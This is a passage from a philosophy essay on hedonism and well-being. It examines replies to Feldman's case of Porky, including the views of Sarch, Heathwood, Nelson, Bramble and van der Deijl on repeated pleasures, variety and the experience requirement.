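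value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × worthiness of *this person's* taking pleasure of *that intensity* for *that duration* in the object

An ideal observer would presumably approve a little less of Jim Bob's endless pleasure in one home run and a little more of Jill's pleasure in works she made herself, which would break the ties. But Sarch claims only that Betty Ann comes out slightly ahead, while DePaul's intuition was that she is far ahead.

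If Porky's pleasures have a fixed positive weight, his total will still exceed an ordinary person's if he lives long enough. On the wider notion, worthiness could fall as a pleasure goes on, and his total may then stop growing. If the weight halved whenever the duration doubled, for example, a pleasure would be worth no more after eighty years than after forty. This works only if all his years in the sty count as one long pleasure. If each afternoon is a separate episode, each is of ordinary length, and the observer has no reason to give the ten-thousandth less weight unless she may also consider the 9,999 before it.

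Widening worthiness in this way also conflicts with the principle that intrinsic value depends only on intrinsic features. Feldman respected this principle by making objects parts of pleasures. Jack and Jill take pleasure in the same object, that a certain work is beautiful, and neither pleasure includes who made the work. If Jill's pleasure is worth more because she made the work, the pleasure's value depends on something outside the pleasure, just as it would if a pleasure were higher because poetry caused it. Sarch relies on the same principle when he criticises Mill, so he cannot easily give it up.

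No choice of weights can meet Sarch's last objection. He imagines a man who, through a genetic fluke, cannot feel bodily or attitudinal pleasure or pain. The man is active and pursues worthwhile goals with great success because nothing frightens or distracts him. DAIAH implies that his life has no value for him, since any weight multiplied by zero is zero. It also implies that he is no better off than someone equally incapable of feeling who spends a lifetime watching paint dry. Feldman accepts that, on IAH, a life without attitudinal pleasure or pain has no value. Sarch finds this incredible and thinks the successful man's life is at least somewhat good for him. Adams is tempted to agree that excellence has some value for a person who doesn't enjoy it, though he calls a life rich only in unenjoyed excellence "no life to wish on a friend".

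One reply is that the case is impossible. On Feldman's account, attitudinal pleasure need not involve any feelings, so the man's coldness does not show that he lacks it. On Heathwood's analysis of pleasure in terms of desire, a man who wants to reach his goals for their own sake and knows that he has reached them is pleased. Sarch would have to hold that people can get exactly what they want and not be pleased at all. That seems possible, since some people describe feeling nothing after a success they had worked towards for years, but it is harder to imagine this being true of someone's whole life.

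A hedonist can also reply that the intuition may come from admiring the man's life for his achievements, rather than from judging that it is good for him. Heathwood draws the same distinction in defence of lives like Porky's.

To show that the intuition is about well-being, Sarch argues that most people would prefer a life without pleasure or pain to being dead, even if nobody else depended on them. If such a life were worth nothing to them, they should be indifferent. He considers the objection that people irrationally fear death, and replies that evolution may well have produced the fear without making it irrational. The preference is still weak evidence, because someone who imagines staying alive to see what happens next is probably imagining the pleasure of satisfying their curiosity.

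If Sarch is right about the successful man, something besides pleasure is good for people, and Porky's life may be poor simply because it lacks that other good. There would then be no need to discount his pleasures. Sarch defends a theory of this kind, in which happiness and success are separate components of well-being.

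## Replies that do without Feldman's revisions

A hedonist can reject a premise of the argument without weighting pleasures by their objects or adding a second good such as success. Chris Heathwood holds that Porky is well off, while Bramble holds that he isn't and that hedonism can explain why.

### Accepting that Porky is well off

Heathwood suggests in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that people are really rating such lives on scales of dignity, virtue or achievement. This would explain why extending Porky's life doesn't improve their opinion of it, since more years in the sty bring him more pleasure but no more dignity.

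Heathwood also distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. If a thirsty man drinks from a polluted river, quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, but drinking is bad for him all things considered because he falls ill. A hedonist can say that Porky's pleasures are good in themselves, but that he made a mistake in moving to the sty if he would have enjoyed life among people more. Readers who think his life a waste may be comparing it with the life he could have had, which doesn't show that the life he did have was a poor one.

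Bramble calls Heathwood's position "an extremely large bullet to bite". We can test how large by replacing the pigs with a pleasure that disgusts nobody, such as a hot bath. Many people will still think that a man who spends forty years in the bath has a life that is worse for him than an ordinary one.

Roger Crisp, another hedonist, describes a similar case. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at seventy-seven. Or it can choose the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but which can live as long as the soul likes. Crisp expects the soul to choose Haydn's life.

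Heathwood can reply that the bather and the oyster still lack achievement. A better test would compare the bather with a woman who has no more achievement, virtue or dignity than he does and gets the same amount of pleasure, but from gossip, card games, silly films and trips to the seaside. If her life seems no better for her than his does for him, Heathwood's explanation gains support. If it still seems better, the three scales he names don't explain why. He could add another, such as how interesting a life is, but a defender who can always add a scale can explain away any judgement about welfare.

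In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) defends a theory that counts every pleasure in full, and accepts that on this theory a life of only base pleasures could be as good as a more refined one. Nelson suggests that critics of such lives are mistaken about how much welfare they contain, whereas Heathwood thinks the critics are judging something other than welfare.

On Nelson's hypothesis, people correctly regard pleasure as good in itself, but they unknowingly come to regard other things that regularly bring people pleasure as good in themselves too. They make this mistake about friendship, knowledge and achievement, so a life without them, like Porky's, seems poor however pleasant it is. They don't make it about money or medicine, which are by definition means to something else, or about eating and bathing, which people usually do for some further purpose. To explain why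 the oyster's life never seems as good as Haydn's, however long it lasts, Nelson adds a "monotony threshold". People unconsciously refuse to rate a life above a certain level if all its pleasures are of one sort, because monotony is usually unpleasant.

Nelson argues that if this hypothesis explains people's intuitions as well as the assumption that they are accurate does, nobody is entitled to use those intuitions against hedonism. He doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. An opponent could argue the same way about the intuition that pleasure is good. Perhaps people have it only because they usually want pleasure, and what is really good for them is getting what they want. Nelson answers that pleasure directly seems good, whereas people only infer that friendship is good in itself. But this claim is part of his hypothesis, not evidence for it, and to many readers Porky's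 life seems poor just as directly as pleasure seems good.

### Experiments on moral judgement and happiness

Heathwood's explanation would be more credible if people's opinions of someone's character or conduct affected how well they thought that person's life was going. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) reviews experiments on a closely related question.

Sven Nyholm gave 182 undergraduates descriptions of a doctor called Richard. In one, Richard treats the wounded in a Red Cross field hospital. In the other, he carries out executions and painful experiments in a Nazi death camp. In both, he feels occasional pleasure, equally frequent distress and a strong sense of fulfilment. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Richard is happy. The average was 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi doctor.

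These two stories differ in many ways, but Jonathan Phillips and colleagues found a similar effect when all their participants read the same story about a gay character. Those who considered his way of life immoral rated his happiness 3.83 on average, while the others rated it 5.02.

In both studies, moral disapproval went with a drop of more than a point, enough to turn mild agreement into mild disagreement. Disapproval could therefore also be lowering people's opinion of Porky's life. But the participants were rating happiness, and few readers deny that Porky is happy. Nyholm also suggests that virtue may be part of what people ordinarily mean by happiness, rather than treating his result as evidence of confusion. If people think of well-being in the same way, they aren't confusing two scales when they rate a bad man's life low, and Heathwood would have to argue that virtue is no part of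 welfare.

Jay Van Bavel and colleagues asked people to rate the same actions either morally or by their practical and pleasurable results. The moral ratings were faster and more extreme, and people could switch between the two kinds within seconds. Buscicchi thinks that people's responses to Nozick's machine resemble the moral ratings, and responses to Porky may do so too. But if people can switch so easily, they should be able to set morality aside when reminded to consider only what is good for Porky. This makes it harder to dismiss a low opinion of his life that persists after the reminder.

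Readers may also fail to accept what a thought experiment stipulates. Nozick tells them to ignore their obligations to others when deciding whether to enter the experience machine. Buscicchi reports that some people still refused because of their responsibilities, and that one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Readers of Feldman's example may likewise keep imagining the disease, loneliness and boredom that he rules out. If so, they are rating a less pleasant life than the one he describes, and their low rating is no objection to hedonism.

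### Bramble's two claims

Bramble agrees with the critics that Porky's life is not high in well-being. He gives two reasons to think a hedonist can say so.

Bramble first claims that bodily pleasures are not especially pleasurable. When people call a pleasure intense, they may mean either that it is hard to miss or that it is highly pleasurable. An orgasm is hard to miss because it comes on suddenly, has a definite location in the body and doesn't require attention to anything else. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience, and come while the person is absorbed in a friend or a book. Bramble concludes that there may be much more pleasure in them than people notice.

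He supports this with Daniel Haybron's example of a whining refrigerator. Its owner has stopped noticing the noise, and realises only when it stops that it has been causing a headache and making life unpleasant. The example shows that people can overlook how they feel, but not that they overlook more pleasure when reading than when having sex.

Bramble thinks people want pleasures because they feel good. Choi objects in *Avoiding the Swine* that people should then want the greatest pleasures most, yet many crave sex and drugs far more than learning. Bramble could answer that people crave the pleasures they notice. He would then have to accept that how strongly people desire something is a poor guide to how pleasurable it is, which would leave him with less evidence for his own ranking.

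Bramble's first claim, however, does not answer a version of the case in which each of Porky's afternoons is more pleasurable than the best moment of anyone's marriage, even counting pleasures that people fail to notice. The claim is a generalisation about actual human pleasures, and Bramble allows exceptions. He also holds that a feeling is a pleasure because of how it feels, which does not rule out a supremely pleasurable bodily feeling. Even in Feldman's version, the claim implies only that each of Porky's days is less valuable, and Porky can make up for that by living longer.

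Crisp tries to prevent this by arguing that some enjoyments exceed any amount of others. Perhaps no quantity of lemonade could give someone as much enjoyment as *Pride and Prejudice*. Van der Deijl (2018) replies in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* that an oyster that gains a steady amount of enjoyment each year would eventually overtake Haydn, just as Porky overtakes the ordinary woman. Crisp can avoid that result only by denying that one numerical scale measures both enjoyments. He would then need to explain what, other than their aesthetic value, puts Haydn's enjoyments beyond the scale.

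Bramble's second claim is that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from pleasures the person has already had, adds nothing in itself to the well-being of the person's life as a whole. The claim applies however intense Porky's pleasures are. New friends and films can bring new pleasures, since enjoying Hitchcock's *Vertigo* is unlike enjoying Kubrick's *2001*, but bodily pleasures soon become "just more of the same". If the sty offers twenty kinds of pleasure and Porky has had them all by the end of his first year, the next thirty-nine years add nothing, and neither would a longer life there.

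This explains why his life never becomes excellent, however long it lasts. It also implies that a painless death after the first year would not have made him any worse off. Someone who thinks that Porky benefits at least a little from his later years will find this hard to accept.

### Varied pleasures and repeated coffee

Heathwood replied to Bramble that one can stipulate more variety. Porky could do different things with the pigs, visit other farms with new scenery, move on to other animals, and add drugs and bondage equipment, all without becoming bored or addicted.

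Bramble concedes that this might add some new kinds of pleasure, but doubts that it would add many. Porky doesn't love the pigs as individuals, appreciate the scenery or learn anything about himself. New animals and new farms would mostly give him the same pleasures.

Choi complains that Bramble gives no criterion for how much diversity is enough. Bramble's answer also fits badly with his first claim, that people are poor judges of their own pleasures and miss much of what they feel. If that is right, it is hard to see how Bramble can be confident that Porky's pleasures with one animal feel the same as those with another.

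Heathwood could also stipulate that Porky's bodily pleasures feel as different from one another as a Chopin nocturne does from a Beatles song, and that he discovers new ones all his life. Bramble's second claim would then give no reason to rate his life low. Some readers may view this Porky more favourably, which would support Bramble's emphasis on diversity. Those who think his life just as poor as before must have had some other reason for their judgement.

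Bramble also has to reconcile the claim that repetition adds nothing with ordinary lives. He considers Mary, who enjoys her coffee every morning in what seems to be exactly the same way. He replies that many such pleasures are subtly new, since Mary may come to appreciate coffee more deeply or drink it in new company. Even a purely repeated pleasure can be useful, because it relaxes or refreshes her and so helps her reach new ones.

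Neither reply applies to Mary's last cup of coffee. Suppose it tastes and feels exactly like thousands before it, she will die in her sleep an hour later, and she wouldn't have missed it. The pleasure is neither new nor useful, so on Bramble's view it adds nothing to her life. He distinguishes how well off someone is at a time from how good her life is as a whole, so he could say that Mary is doing well at that moment. But he also holds that only the life as a whole is worth promoting for a person's own sake. It follows that a nurse who brings Mary the coffee does nothing worth doing for Mary's sake, though most people would probably call it a small kindness.

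Pain raises a further difficulty for Bramble, which Timmerman and Pereira (2019) present as a dilemma in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't, he must accept an implausible asymmetry. Suppose Mary's coffee always burns her tongue slightly. Another cup would make her life a little worse, even if she enjoyed the taste far more than she minded the burn. If repeated pains don't count either, a prisoner's thousandth identical electric shock does him no harm in itself. Timmerman and Pereira argue that a life of eternal pleasure can then be no better than one of eternal suffering. Bramble could avoid the dilemma by counting both repeated pleasures and repeated pains, but he would lose his best answer to the case of Porky.

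### Value in experience besides pleasure

Against Bramble's second claim, van der Deijl argues that nothing about pleasure itself explains why the first of two identical pleasures should count and the second should not. Bramble compares pleasure to colour. A small painting in many bright colours is more colourful than a huge one in drab brown, and adding more of the same brown doesn't make the huge one more colourful. Van der Deijl thinks the comparison fails. A meal of many small dishes that taste merely fine may be better than a plate of one's favourite food, but it isn't more pleasurable. If variety makes the meal better, then variety has value of its own, in addition to the value of pleasure.

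Van der Deijl accepts that Porky's case refutes hedonism, but he keeps the generalisation suggested by Silvio's unnoticed tumours, that nothing affects well-being unless it affects how life feels. Bramble calls this the experience requirement and regards it as the best reason for being a hedonist. Van der Deijl replies that the requirement doesn't imply that pleasure is the only good thing about experience. In his theory, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well off someone is up to a certain level. Above that level, other features of experience, including novelty, self-understanding, beauty and human compassion, matter more and more. They count only if the person also gets some pleasure, so a new experience that someone doesn't enjoy at all doesn't benefit them.

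Porky's pleasures raise him to the level but not above it. Van der Deijl assumes that a life at this level is worth living but not great. Porky is better off than someone in agony but worse off than most people with a decent balance of pleasure over pain. More years in the sty don't change this.

Van der Deijl also gives evidence that doesn't depend on disgust. Some people with Alzheimer's disease seem stuck in a joyful mood, and may feel more pleasure than many healthy people do. They still seem to lack something, which he identifies as the ability to understand their experiences and connect them with one another. Heathwood could say that what they have lost is dignity. But someone who wishes, for a patient's own sake, that the patient could remember her children does not seem to be thinking about the patient's dignity.

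The claim that Porky's well-being has a ceiling needs more defence. Van der Deijl asks hedonists why the same pleasure should be worth less because of how much pleasure came before it, and they can ask him the same question. The absence of compassion explains why Porky gains nothing from compassion, but not why another pleasant year adds nothing. A pluralist could answer that perhaps pleasure can improve a life only so far without other goods, just as more water eventually stops helping a plant that gets no light. Hedonists can't give this answer, because they hold that pleasure is the only good.

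Because van der Deijl accepts the experience requirement, Porky needs the experience of compassion, not compassion itself. If he vividly hallucinated affectionate friends and enjoyed the experience, his well-being could rise above the ceiling even though he was still alone with the pigs. Readers who think he would be no better off, because he would still have no friends, must reject the experience requirement as well as hedonism.
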